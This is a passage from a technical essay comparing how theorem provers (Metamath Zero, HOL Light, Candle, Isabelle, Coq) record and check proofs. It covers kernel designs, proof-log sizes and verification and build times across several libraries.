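Carneiro had to contrive a case that reaches the bound. It uses a theorem T about a number a, whose statement contains the number *n* written as *n* successor symbols in front of 0. A proof applies T to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n*, discards the results and proves something trivial. Each number needs only one more symbol than the one before, so with sharing the proof's length is proportional to *n*. But each time the proof applies T, the verifier must match all *n* successor symbols in its statement, so the total time is proportional to *n*². If *n* is 1,000, a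 proof of several thousand instructions would take about a million matching steps. Carneiro considers this unrealistic, since long statements are rare and a single proof seldom uses one repeatedly. The bound also covers files written to waste the verifier's time.

### Set.mm in 195 milliseconds

In 2019, Carneiro translated set.mm, then 34 MB of text with over 34,000 proofs, into MM0's binary format. The verifier checked the result in 195 ± 5 milliseconds on one thread of a 3.9 GHz Intel i7. It used less than 1 MB of memory, presumably not counting the file itself, even on the stress tests in set.mm. The verifier clears its store of expressions after each proof and reads the file in place, without converting it into other data structures.

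Carneiro also ran O'Rear's verifier on the original set.mm, again on one thread of a 3.9 GHz i7, and it took 927 ± 28 milliseconds. MM0 was nearly five times as fast on much the same mathematics. He warns that this is "not a fair comparison", because the translation adds information and rearranges the proofs to make them quicker to check, and the 195 milliseconds don't include the translation. They also don't include checking set.mm's definitions, which the translator left as axioms. The result still shows how fast a verifier can be once another program has prepared the file. Ordinary Metamath files don't take much longer to check, since metamath-knife needed 0.57 seconds in 2025 for a larger set.mm on another machine.

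Carneiro also compares the 195 milliseconds with the hour or more that Isabelle, Coq and Lean took to compile their standard libraries, a difference he puts at four to five orders of magnitude. He calls this comparison unfair too, but takes the size of the gap as a sign that design matters. Like Mathlib's build time, those times include running tactics, so they don't measure the proof format alone.

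### Producing a proof and checking it

Carneiro's development of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for natural numbers, gives a cleaner measurement because he timed both compiling and verifying the same theorems. He wrote it in Metamath One (MM1), a language with tactics for writing MM0 proofs. In the 2020 paper, it had about 1,000 theorems, from propositional logic to lists and recursion. Compiling the source into a proof file took 5.5 ± 1 seconds. Verifying the file took 2 ± 0.05 milliseconds, less than a two-thousandth of the time.

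The ratio partly reflects how much effort went into each program. Carneiro notes that he had not optimised the compiler as aggressively as the verifier. A faster compiler would narrow the gap, but even one a hundred times as fast would have taken 55 milliseconds, so checking would still have been much faster than compiling. The library has since grown to 2,687 theorems in the dissertation.

### What the producer has to supply

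The source proof of a1i is three names, "mp a1 h", where h is the hypothesis. The compiler turns them into the 16 instructions. It first works out which expression replaces each variable, then adds the conclusion of every step. Next it finds duplicates by giving equal expressions the same number. Any expression that occurs more than once gets a Save instruction at its first use and a Ref at each later use.

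A checker that could work out substitutions would need only the names of the theorems and the proofs of their hypotheses. Metamath stores the substitutions too, and MM0 also stores the conclusion of each step. Each addition reduces the work the checker has to do. Sharing repeated expressions keeps them from taking up much space.

The compiler can't always fill in what the author leaves out. In MM1, a proof of P → P can be as short as "ax_mp (ax_mp ax_2 ax_1) ax_1", but this leaves one formula undetermined. Any formula would make the proof valid, but the author has to specify one because the verifier doesn't fill it in. Carneiro chooses P, which gives the same five lines as the proof in set.mm. The format has an optional instruction, Sorry, for a missing step, but any file that uses it fails verification.

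Translating from Metamath can also add theorems. A Metamath theorem about x and y may cover both the case where they are the same variable and the case where they differ. MM0 always treats variables with different names as distinct, so the translator sometimes has to write two theorems. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of variables, from 5 for three variables to 115,975 for ten. Carneiro regards this as a theoretical problem, because variables in actual theorems are nearly always meant to be distinct.

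### Progress since 2019

The work of verifying the MM0 verifier remains unfinished. Carneiro set out the design in his dissertation, and *Metamath Zero dissertation defense* (2022) announced its defence for 13 June 2022. By then he had written a formal specification of MM0, from reading the text to checking the proofs. He had also specified about 89 of the roughly 1,500 instructions in Intel's x86 instruction set. A third file combines the two specifications to state the final theorem, that a particular machine-code program accepts only MM0 files whose theorems are provable. To prove it, he designed a programming language, Metamath C, whose compiler is meant to produce a correctness proof along with each program.

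The dissertation describes the final theorem as "not yet complete", and in July 2026 the MM0 project's *Metamath Zero* page still said that a proof would come "eventually". Until that proof exists, users have to trust the C verifier because it is small and readable, much as they trust a Metamath verifier. Carneiro expected the finished system to check its own correctness thousands of times faster than CakeML, a verified compiler whose proof takes about 14 hours to run, but he had no reliable figures for this projection.

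The tools have advanced further than the proof. A compiler written in Rust has replaced the Haskell one and works with the Visual Studio Code editor, although most of the translators still exist only in the deprecated Haskell program. Other people have written a few verifiers, some of them unfinished. Carneiro used a translation to bring Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers from set.mm into Lean. Translating proofs from MM0 to OpenTheory makes them about 30 times larger, which the MM0 project attributes to limits in OpenTheory's axioms.

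MM0 has few users. Its GitHub page had 401 stars, and the project still recommends translating set.mm as the best way to get a large set of test proofs. Carneiro says he has not seriously promoted the system and doesn't expect the world to switch to it. As a result, the speed measurements come from its designer and rest mainly on one carefully minimised library. He had planned to try larger and less tidy libraries, where tactics produce long proofs that nobody has shortened by hand.

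## HOL Light: a small kernel that does not keep proofs

In HOL Light, tactics generate most of the proof steps and nobody shortens the results by hand, so its libraries are the untidy kind that Carneiro still wanted to test. Users seldom notice how long these proofs are, because HOL Light discards them. John Harrison wrote the system in OCaml, a strictly typed programming language. Its logic is higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions and predicates as well as numbers. *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) puts HOL Light's kernel at about 400 lines of code.

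### One type and ten rules

Inside the kernel, a theorem is a pair, made up of a list of assumptions and a conclusion. The OCaml definition, which Blanqui (2024), in *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq*, quotes, fits on one line:

type thm = Sequent of (term list * term)

As in any LCF system, other code has to call the kernel's functions to get a new theorem. HOL Light has ten of them for inference:

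| Rule | Input | Resulting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | an expression t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | ⊢ s = t and ⊢ t = u | ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | ⊢ s = t and ⊢ u = v | ⊢ s(u) = t(v) |
| ABS | ⊢ s = t | ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | the expression (λx. t) x | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | a statement p | p ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p | ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | q ⊢ p and p ⊢ q | ⊢ p = q |
| INST | a theorem | the same theorem with variables replaced |
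| INST_TYPE | a theorem | the same theorem with type variables replaced |

λx. s means the function that maps x to s. The table leaves out any further assumptions, which the rules carry along. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) also lists three axioms of HOL Light: an infinite type exists, two functions are equal if they agree on every input, and there is an operator for choosing an object with a given property.

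Users can add a new symbol only as an abbreviation for an existing expression, and a new type only after proving that it will have at least one member. Neither kind of addition can introduce a false statement the way df-easy could in Metamath. But the command new_axiom adds unproved statements, so a gate would have to forbid it.

Equality is the only logical symbol the kernel starts with, and HOL Light defines all the others from it. "True" stands for (λp. p) = (λp. p), which REFL proves directly. "P implies Q" stands for (P ∧ Q) = P, where ∧ means "and". P ∧ Q itself stands for an equation between two functions.

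Hales and colleagues consider a false theorem extremely unlikely unless a user deliberately attacks the system. That exception matters when checking a stranger's proof, because HOL Light's scripts are OCaml programs and replaying the proof means running the stranger's code.

### "P implies P" in two calls

A user can prove "P implies P" as follows:

1. ASSUME P returns the theorem P ⊢ P.
2. DISCH takes P and this theorem and returns ⊢ P → P.

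The calls correspond to the start rule and implication introduction. ASSUME belongs to the kernel, but DISCH is an ordinary function that calls the kernel many times. Since P → P abbreviates (P ∧ P) = P, DISCH has to prove that equation first:

- From P ⊢ P, it derives P ⊢ P ∧ P.
- It assumes P ∧ P and derives P, which gives P ∧ P ⊢ P.
- DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE combines these two theorems into ⊢ (P ∧ P) = P.
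- EQ_MP and the definition of the arrow turn the equation into ⊢ P → P.

The first of these steps is long because it also requires unfolding the definition of ∧. Wang (2024), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking*, counts 55 inference steps for introducing a single ∧.

When DISCH returns, the program keeps no record of these steps, only a pair containing an empty list and the statement P → P.

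### Loading a library means proving it again

Closing HOL Light discards the theorems too, and the user has to replay the library's scripts to get them back. People therefore normally start work in HOL Light by replaying scripts, which is also how they recheck a library.

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that starting HOL Light and loading all the libraries they might need took up to 20 minutes on an unspecified machine. They planned to run thousands of copies at once to train a machine-learning prover, and each copy would have had to wait. They instead loaded a minimal core and registered only the statements of the other theorems, which took seconds. Since each copy then relied on theorems it had not proved, they wrote a separate program to convert finished proofs into OCaml code and run them through the kernel. Ordinary users can avoid the wait by building an image of the system with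 its sources already loaded, as the *hol light* README explains, but starting from an image doesn't recheck anything.

The base library now loads much faster than that. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) reports 1 minute 10 seconds. For Multivariate, a library of more than 20,000 theorems, mostly in analysis, it reports two and a half hours, including the time to write every proof step to disk, on an Intel i9-13950HX with 32 threads and 128 GB of memory. The performance table in *Export HOL-Light proofs to Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq*, the documentation for their tool, lists 4 minutes for recording the base library, more than three times its normal loading time. If the same ratio holds for Multivariate, it would load in an estimated 45 minutes without recording.

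### Recording the steps

To get a proof out of HOL Light, someone has to change the kernel. Blanqui's program hol2dk adds a third component to each theorem, a number that identifies it. Whenever the kernel applies a rule, it also writes a line to disk with the name of the rule and the numbers of the theorems it used. A log for "P implies P" could then have two entries:

- Theorem 0: ASSUME, applied to P
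- Theorem 1: DISCH, applied to P and theorem 0

This short log is possible only if DISCH counts as one step. When Blanqui first recorded each kernel call separately, the base library, with 2,834 named theorems, came to 14.3 million steps. He reduced the number in two stages, on an i9-13950HX with 64 GB of memory:

| What the log contains | Steps | File size | Time to check and record |
|---|---|---|---|
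| Nothing | none | none | 1 min 14 s |
| Every kernel call | 14.3 million | 5.5 GB | 2 min 9 s |
| Common derived rules as single steps | 8.5 million | 3 GB | 1 min 44 s |
| Only steps that a theorem needs, after simplification | 3.4 million | about 3 GB | further processing afterwards |

The first reduction came from logging rules such as DISCH as if they belonged to the kernel. Half of this reduction was due to variable renaming. The expressions λx. x and λy. y mean the same thing, but HOL Light must prove them equal, whereas many other systems treat them as identical.

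In the second reduction, hol2dk first removes unnecessary inferences. If a proof derives s = t by combining s = s with s = t, hol2dk keeps only the second equation. It then finds the steps on which no theorem depends, about 60% of those remaining. Some became useless through the simplification, and others came from tactics that failed. HOL Light's log therefore contains parts of abandoned searches, which a stored Metamath proof would not. The file stays at about 3 GB because hol2dk marks the useless steps in a separate index without deleting them.

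Even the shortened log consists largely of reasoning about equality. In hol2dk's statistics for the base library, MK_COMB, REFL, EQ_MP and TRANS make up 57% of the steps. ASSUME and DISCH account for about 1% each.

Hol2dk also uses sharing when it translates the log, by naming repeated expressions. When Blanqui translated the base library for Dedukti, a checker that can represent the rules of many logics, the result was 1.3 GB. Even with sharing, the definitions of these names took up 570 MB of that total.

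Sharing can conflict with parallel processing. Blanqui's translation of the library for Lambdapi, a proof assistant that also reads Dedukti files, took 5 minutes on one thread. Giving each theorem its own file let 32 jobs run at once and cut the time to 42 seconds. The separate files could no longer share one list of named types, so those lists grew from 308 KB to 23 MB in total, still a small part of the 1.1 GB of output. The named expressions took no more space than before, because different theorems seldom contain the same expressions.

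### OpenTheory and a larger kernel

A file in the OpenTheory exchange format, called an article, is a list of instructions for a simple virtual machine, much like a proof file in MM0. Assaf and Burel (2015) report in *Translating HOL to Dedukti* that OpenTheory verified its standard library in about 5 seconds, while Dedukti took about four times as long on their translation. After compression, the translated files were three to four times the size of the articles. Assaf and Burel too had to share proofs, expressions and types to keep the files manageable.

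The OpenTheory format seems to leave little room for easy savings. *ProofCloud* (2024) compared versions 5 and 6 on a 3.3 GHz Intel i5-4590 and found that version 6 made articles about 7% smaller and checking about 5% faster. Wang obtained much larger savings with HOLALA, a modified HOL Light in which he changed the kernel that produces the proofs.

HOLALA's kernel has "implies" and "for all" as basic symbols, with four more rules for them. DISCH introduces an implication, and MP (modus ponens) uses one. GEN introduces "for all", and SPEC applies a "for all" statement to a particular object. Wang also redefined "true" and "and" in terms of these symbols. Introducing "and" then took 31 steps instead of 55, and introducing "or" took 21 instead of 156. Wang proved the old definitions of "implies" and "for all" as theorems to repair the proofs that mention them explicitly.

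For the standard theory library, he measured the following, with all file sizes after compression:

| | HOL Light | HOLALA | HOLALA as a share of HOL Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5,376 KB | 3,460 KB | 64% |
| Translation to Dedukti | 55.98 s | 32.57 s | 58% |
| Dedukti files | 16,092 KB | 10,448 KB | 65% |
| Checking by Dedukti | 30.75 s | 19.05 s | 62% |

Wang doesn't say which machine he used, so his 30.75 seconds isn't directly comparable with the times from 2015. Both columns in his experiment come from the same library, though, and checking time fell nearly in proportion to file size.

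This reduction requires a kernel with fourteen rules instead of ten. Wang writes that HOLALA loses no reliability, but he acknowledges that each additional rule makes soundness harder to guarantee, and he offers no proof that his kernel is sound. Hol2dk achieves part of the same reduction with less risk by logging DISCH as one step while the HOL Light kernel still carries out all the smaller steps. The receiving system then has to justify DISCH, which is easy in Coq because implication introduction is built into its logic.

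### Checking the exported proofs in Coq

Blanqui wanted to make HOL Light's theorems available in Coq, with Dedukti's language as an intermediate step. Coq's checking time for the base library fell as the translation improved. It was 6 hours with an early release of the hol2dk package, 31 minutes 35 seconds in Blanqui's 2024 paper, and 18 minutes 4 seconds in the package's April 2024 documentation. The newest figure is 10 minutes 23 seconds, with Coq 8.20.0. The time for Dedukti's own checker fell from about 14 minutes to 4 minutes 11 seconds.

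These are elapsed times, and the three recent Coq runs used 16 or 32 parallel jobs. HOL Light replays the same library, including proof searches, in 1 minute 10 seconds, so it finds the proofs again much faster than Coq checks the finished ones. Coq has to read and check about 1 GB of text, while HOL Light makes its kernel calls directly in memory and saves no proofs.

The gap is similar for Multivariate. In the newest run, HOL Light's log takes up 135 GB and contains 85 million useful steps. Blanqui and Gontard translated it in 1 hour 9 minutes into 91 GB of Coq files, which Coq checked in 21 hours. In 2024, Coq had been unable to check them. Blanqui and Gontard made the check possible by splitting large proofs into several files and letting each proof depend on the statements of earlier theorems without loading their proofs. The published Coq package contains only definitions and statements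 because the proofs are too large. Users who want to check the proofs receive a script that regenerates the files.

A translated theorem is of little use if it is about HOL Light's own version of the real numbers. Blanqui and Gontard therefore replace HOL Light's types and functions with Coq's, after proving in about 8,000 lines of Coq that the two versions have the same properties. Linking the result to Mathematical Components, a large set of Coq libraries, makes checking slower again, because importing these libraries takes more than 7 seconds for every generated file. The base library then takes 50 minutes to check, and Multivariate takes several days.

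Blanqui and Gontard mention Lean as a possible target for the same method. Lean users would have to prove again that the two systems' definitions correspond, because the existing proofs work only in Coq.

### Flyspeck: a replay of thousands of hours

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales proved it with Samuel Ferguson in 1998, but the referees could not fully check the computer calculations. Hales announced the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof. Most of the work took place in HOL Light.

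The project's main statement is that the conjecture follows from the results of three large computations. HOL Light takes about five hours to prove this from its scripts on a 2 GHz processor. Hales and colleagues also recorded the kernel steps and fed them into a fresh HOL Light session without the tactics, which took about 40 minutes. They attribute the difference to the search that the scripts repeat. Recording saved time here because the steps went back into a HOL Light kernel and needed no translation into another logic. Coq, which did need a translation, took longer than the original replay. HOL Zero, a related system built with particular attention to trustworthiness, also accepted the recorded proof.

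The longest computation by far was the proof of nearly a thousand inequalities, which the project split into more than 23,000 smaller ones. HOL Light proved them in about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's Azure cloud in July and August 2014. Most runs used 32 cores in parallel, so the elapsed time was under a week. A second run that October, on 60 Xeon processors at 2.3 GHz, took about 9,370 processor-hours over six days and gave identical results.

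The method replaces numbers with intervals that are certain to contain them. Hales and colleagues illustrate it with the function x − arctan(x) for x between 1 and 2. Simple interval arithmetic shows only that its value lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not rule out a negative value. A more careful estimate using the derivatives at the midpoint gives 0.108 to 0.927, which proves that the function is positive. When an estimate is too rough, the program divides the interval and tries again. An unverified search first finds the divisions needed, and HOL Light then proves the result.

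Every arithmetic operation in that second stage is a HOL Light theorem derived through the kernel. The original C++ program was much faster because it used the processor's own arithmetic. A recorded proof would save less here than it did for the main statement, because it would leave out the search for the right divisions but still contain the arithmetic as a very long list of steps.

The project proved the inequalities in many parallel sessions, but HOL Light cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without proving it again. To get around this, the project wrote a modified version that saves a fingerprint of each theorem, computed from the statement and the full history of its definitions and axioms. Another session accepts the theorem if the fingerprints match. The project used this version only to combine the inequalities into one theorem. Another of the three computations, a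 classification of graphs, was done in Isabelle and not translated into HOL Light. The proof of the conjecture therefore consists of theorems from several sessions and two systems, which people have to combine.

### Candle: a verified version of HOL Light

A small kernel still depends on the OCaml compiler and the rest of the computer. In *Developments in Formal Proofs*, Hales (2014) described the goal of extending verification from HOL Light's kernel down to machine code, and most of the necessary pieces existed by then. Candle achieved this goal in 2022. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use HOL4, another LCF system, to prove that every theorem the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

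CakeML's documentation, *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, explains that the guarantee covers only what the kernel exports through a special output channel. A script can print any text, including something that looks like a theorem, and by default the channel prints to the same place as everything else. A gate would have to redirect the channel and ignore all other output.

Verification also makes it safer to enlarge the kernel. Higher-order logic has no basic rule for computing, so HOL systems calculate by rewriting expressions through many small kernel steps. *Fast Evaluation in HOL* (Myreen, 2024) shows that even adding the numbers in the list 5, 9, 1 takes numerous steps. Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) therefore added a function to Candle's kernel that performs such calculations directly, and extended the soundness proof to cover it. This made some proofs by calculation several orders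 of magnitude faster. Wang's four rules had brought a much smaller gain and had not been proved safe.

The published speed-up applies to calculations, not to loading a library. Candle keeps HOL Light's design, so it also has to run the scripts at the start of a session. The first step in CakeML's instructions for repeating the 2023 experiments, *Benchmarks used for ITP 2023 submission*, is to load the base library. The instructions include no loading time, only the advice to "Wait for some time".

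## Isabelle: proof terms as an option

Isabelle can record proofs with only a change of setting, whereas HOL Light needs a modified kernel. The setting is normally off, so Isabelle follows the LCF design and discards each proof once the kernel has produced the theorem. When the setting is on, each theorem carries a proof term that another program can check.

Isabelle's kernel implements a small metalogic, a logic for describing other logics. Most people use Isabelle/HOL, which builds higher-order logic on top of the metalogic, while Isabelle/ZF builds set theory. Proof terms record steps in the metalogic, so a single checker can check proofs in all these logics.

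### The term for "P implies P"

The metalogic has its own implication sign, ⟹, for saying that one statement follows from another. Isabelle/HOL connects it to the ordinary arrow with an axiom named impI:

(A ⟹ B) ⟹ (A → B)

This is implication introduction written as a formula. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, describe eight building blocks for proof terms. "P implies P" needs five of them:

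| Building block | What it does |
|---|---|
| PAxm | cites an axiom or earlier theorem |
| Appt p t | puts the expression t in place of a variable in the statement that p proves |
| AppP p q | uses the proof q to supply the premise of the statement that p proves |
| AbsP A p | assumes A for the length of the proof p, which gives A ⟹ the result of p |
| PBound i | uses an assumption, counting outwards from the most recent one, which has number 0 |

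The full term, without type information, is:

AppP (Appt (Appt (PAxm impI) P) P) (AbsP P (PBound 0))

The part on the right assumes P and immediately uses it, which proves P ⟹ P. On the left, PAxm cites impI, and the two Appt blocks replace A and B with P. This gives (P ⟹ P) ⟹ (P → P). AppP then combines the two parts to prove P → P.

### What the term leaves out

Isabelle compresses proof terms by default, leaving gaps where a checker can work out the missing expression. Here all three occurrences of P can go:

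AppP (Appt (Appt (PAxm impI) _) _) (AbsP _ (PBound 0))

The checker fills the gaps by starting from the theorem's statement, P → P. The conclusion of impI is A → B, so A and B must both be P. The premise of impI is then P ⟹ P, so the assumption in AbsP must be P. In Metamath's proof of this theorem, 35 of the 40 labels build formulas. Isabelle's term is much shorter, but checking it requires a matching algorithm that a Metamath verifier doesn't need.

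Even a full proof term omits some steps. Isabelle treats (λx. x + 1) 2 and 2 + 1 as the same expression, and likewise λx. f x and f, so the proof term records no step between them. The checker simplifies such expressions before comparing them. Renaming a bound variable also takes no steps, although it takes many in HOL Light.

In Isabelle, by contrast, a proof that unfolds a definition must cite the definition, and a proof of an arithmetic fact such as 12 × 12 = 144 must go through a chain of equations.

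### Why recorded terms become large

Rewriting accounts for much of the growth. Suppose a tactic replaces x + 0 with x inside f(g(h(x + 0))). The theorem x + 0 = x covers only the innermost part. The proof needs another step to show that h(x + 0) = h(x), then one for g and one for f, and each step includes the expressions on both sides. If the change lies 100 functions deep, the proof needs 100 such steps, and the expressions on each side, written out in full, contain a total of 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 function symbols. Sharing would remove most of this repetition because each expression contains the one before it.

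Type classes also make proof terms larger. A type class is a family of types that obey the same laws, such as the rings of algebra. When a proof applies a general theorem about rings to the integers, its term has to include evidence that the integers form a ring. Isabelle finds this evidence automatically, so the user never writes it.

Automatic tactics also tend to find roundabout proofs. Kohlhase and Rabe (2020), in *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries*, single out automatically found parts as a reason for huge proof objects, since these parts can be much larger than necessary. But a proof term leaves out failed attempts, which HOL Light's log includes.

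### The cost of recording

None of this slows ordinary work, because the standard version of Isabelle/HOL never builds the terms. Users who want them can build a separate session, HOL-Proofs. (A session is a set of files that Isabelle processes together.) In March 2023, one user timed both on the same machine with 20 threads:

| Session | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| HOL, no proof terms | 1 min 40 s | 11 min 29 s |
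| HOL-Proofs | 3 min 33 s | 11 min 19 s |

The nearly equal processor times understate how much recording proof terms slows Isabelle. In an older Isabelle session list, HOL-Proofs loads fewer files than HOL, so it probably proved less in about the same processor time.

HOL-Proofs also kept only about three threads busy on average, compared with nearly seven for HOL. Isabelle can normally check a proof in the background while it carries on using the statement. Code in a change made to Isabelle on 2 December 2023 turns this off for some proofs when recording is on. Memory is another limit. Makarius (2014) explains in *HOL-Proofs*, a message to Isabelle's developers, that more parallelism requires more memory in this session. The 2023 log is consistent with this, as it lists 365 seconds of garbage collection (clearing unused memory) beside 599 seconds of processor time for the session's theories.

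After building a session, Isabelle also saves its memory in a file called a heap image, which later sessions load without replaying the proofs.

### A verified checker

Isabelle's kernel is harder to inspect than HOL Light's. Nipkow and Roßkopf report that the code for its theorem type alone is about 2,500 lines long, compared with about 400 for HOL Light's whole kernel. Isabelle's kernel also uses several threads at once, which has led to a soundness bug. Nipkow and Roßkopf decided to check Isabelle's proof terms with a separate program instead of verifying the kernel.

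They defined the metalogic in about 300 lines of Isabelle/HOL, wrote the checker there too, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the metalogic allows it. Isabelle then translated the checker into Standard ML, the main language of Isabelle's own code. For each new theorem, the checker first tests whether the background theory is well formed, for instance whether every type in it exists and has the right number of arguments. It then computes what each part of the proof term proves and compares the result with the theorem's statement.

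Nipkow and Roßkopf ran the checker on an Intel i7-9750H, a laptop processor, at 2.6 GHz with 32 GB of memory. A later version ran on the same model of processor. The times cover the whole Isabelle run. Checking took about 90% of that time in 2021 and slightly more with the later version.

| Logic | Lines, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Lines, later version | Time, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 4,500 | 45 s | 4,500 | 40 s |
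| Set theory (ZF) | 55,000 | 25 min | 55,000 | 12 min |
| Higher-order logic (HOL) | 10,000 | 26 min | 29,000 | 110 min |

In 2021, the checker processed more than five times as many lines of ZF as of HOL in about the same time. Nipkow and Roßkopf profiled it and found that it spent much of its time looking up constants, types and classes, especially when testing well-formedness. It kept this information in association lists, which are lists of names and entries searched from the beginning. In a list of 1,000 constants, an average lookup passes about 500 entries, while a balanced tree would need about ten comparisons. The checker also retests the whole background theory before each theorem, so every new definition slows all later checks. It doesn't share repeated expressions either, so it tests them again each time they occur.

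All these faults are in the program, and better data structures could remove them. Bartlett's C++ verifier for Metamath had a milder form of the same problem until he added hash tables. But part of the difference between ZF and HOL comes from the logic. ZF does not use type classes, so its tests are simpler and its terms smaller. In the later runs, the HOL files on rings took about ten times as long to check as those on natural numbers, although the two groups were similar in size and number of theorems.

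The later version simplifies expressions only when it has to compare two of them, which may be why it halved the time for ZF. On HOL, it covered much more of the library but ran at only about 260 lines per minute, down from 385 in 2021. The added files deal with rings and fields, which rely heavily on type classes.

Both versions are still far from the scale of large projects. The 10,000 lines of 2021 were about 12% of HOL's main library. An operating-system kernel verified in Isabelle/HOL had 480,000 lines of specifications and proofs by 2014, according to Ringer and colleagues. At 260 lines per minute, checking them would take about 30 hours, probably longer because lookups slow down as a theory grows.

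The Chair for Logic and Verification's project page, *SW_GruVe*, lists an efficient checker and support for compressed terms among the project's goals. So far, the checker has had to work on expanded terms. The source change of December 2023 added a second internal format for proof terms alongside the old one, so Isabelle's developers are still working on recording them. The code includes no figures for the change's effect on size or speed.

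The checker guards against errors in Isabelle's kernel, but it wouldn't make a hostile submission safe to open. It runs inside Isabelle, and about 150 lines of unverified code pass it each proof term directly from memory, so someone has to run the submitted scripts first. To avoid that, the recipient would need the proof terms in a file.

### Exporting at scale

Isabelle's largest public library is the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), which works like a scientific journal whose articles are formal proofs. In April 2020, it had 528 articles by 347 authors, with 130 MB of source text in 5,343 files. *Making Isabelle Content Accessible in Knowledge Representation Formats* (Kohlhase, Rabe and Wenzel, 2020) describes an export of the whole archive and Isabelle's own libraries. The export left out the proof terms, which the paper calls "far too big". Isabelle 2020 had an option for exporting the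 terms, but it worked only for small examples.

The export contained every definition and theorem. It replaced each proof with a list of the items the proof depended on, along with the source text of the script. The export took about 22 hours on a server with 8 cores and 80 GB of memory, and produced 65 GB of XML, a text format that surrounds every item with labels. That is about 400 times the size of the combined source.

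The Isabelle export takes up 65 GB, compared with 5.9 GB for the Mathlib export with all its proofs included. Most of the 65 GB is repetition, and a compression program reduced it to 300 MB, by a factor of more than 200. The difference in size therefore reflects the file format more than the two logics.

Adding the proof terms would make the problem far worse. Inside Isabelle, many expressions share the same memory, but a simple export writes each one out separately. Kohlhase and Rabe say this is why nobody had exported the whole AFP with its proof terms by 2020, and they call for research into exports that preserve sharing. In a similar export from Coq, the proof terms were large but manageable. Kohlhase and colleagues expected Isabelle's to be larger, because Coq leaves calculations to the checker and Isabelle writes them out.

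A successful check of an export can also mean very little. Kohlhase and Rabe warn that exporters commonly go through a stage where bugs make unchecked proofs look checked. For example, an exporter might write every theorem file as an empty file, and a checker would find no errors. This can be surprisingly hard to notice in a large library. A gate that reads exports should therefore check that the file contains the requested theorem.

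### Building the Archive of Formal Proofs

Without exported terms, anyone who wants to recheck the AFP has to build it by replaying every script in the current version of Isabelle. A build confirms that the theorems still hold after changes to Isabelle or its libraries, and the developers repair any AFP entry that a change breaks. The build saves only heap images and optional documents. It also compiles and runs any ML programs in the theory files.

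*Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT* gives build times for 2019. Kohlhase and colleagues give a build time for April 2020, on standard hardware with 8 cores and 16 GB of memory.

| Build | Processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle, main sessions, 2019 | 53 min | 7.5 min |
| Isabelle, all sessions, 2019 | 5 h 4 min | 12 min |
| Isabelle and the AFP, 2019 | 42 h 11 min | 1 h 14 min |
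| Isabelle and the AFP, 2020 | about 46 h | 13 h |

The two full builds used similar amounts of processor time, but the second took more than ten times as long to finish. *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT* (2019) reports figures for a full build that kept an average of 34 processor threads busy, while the eight-core machine averaged about 3.5. Different sessions can run in parallel, so a large machine can finish much sooner. Since Isabelle2024, a build can also run across several machines, as *Isabelle as Systems Platform* (2024) describes. The 2019 and 2020 times predate this change and the articles that the AFP has added since.

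Hardware makes an even larger difference for a single session. Isabelle users reported 669 timings for HOL-Analysis, a large library of standard mathematics, on 54 different processors. The fastest build took 107 seconds and the slowest more than 11 hours. Consumer processors did best, usually with 8 to 16 threads, and the amount of heap memory made little difference. An Isabelle build time therefore means little unless the processor and thread count are reported with it.

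### Sledgehammer: one long search, then many short ones

Build times would be much longer if Isabelle had to repeat every search that went into writing the proofs. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's best-known tool for finding proofs, avoids this by doing the expensive part once, while the user is writing. Suppose the goal says that if a divides b, and b divides c, then a divides c + b. Sledgehammer proceeds roughly as follows:

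1. It selects theorems from the library that look relevant, often several hundred.
2. It translates them and the goal into the languages of external automatic provers, which search for a proof.
3. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which theorems the proof used, and tries to shorten the list.
4. It tests whether one of Isabelle's own tactics can prove the goal from these few theorems, and offers the user a line of script.

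In this case the line could be:

by (metis dvd_add dvd_trans)

Metis is a small automatic prover inside Isabelle. By dvd_trans, if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. By dvd_add, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. Each time Isabelle replays the line, metis searches for a proof again, but from these two theorems instead of hundreds. Metis turns the proof it finds into kernel steps, so a bug in an external prover cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem. The external provers don't run during the build.

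Some external provers return every step of their proofs, and Sledgehammer can turn these steps into a script in Isar, Isabelle's language for structured proofs. Blanchette, one of Sledgehammer's developers, reports that some users pick useful parts out of these "semi-intelligible Isar monsters", while others find them too broken or ugly. Most users prefer the one-line version, which is easier to read and maintain even though metis has to repeat its search.

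Since Isabelle2025, once metis succeeds, Isabelle can work out which expressions replaced the variables in each theorem and write them into the script. In the line above, dvd_trans might become dvd_trans [of a b c]. The script gets slightly longer, but metis no longer has to find those substitutions when Isabelle replays the proof.

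## Coq: proof terms that leave computation to the kernel

Coq has been renamed Rocq, and many of its commands and packages now use the new name. It always builds a proof term and saves it with the theorem. Isabelle's proof terms leave out a few kinds of simplification but spell out arithmetic equation by equation. Coq's proof terms leave out the arithmetic as well, and the kernel redoes it every time it checks the proof.

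### A proof as a program

In Coq, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. For "P implies P", the function only has to return its input:

fun (P : Prop) (p : P) => p

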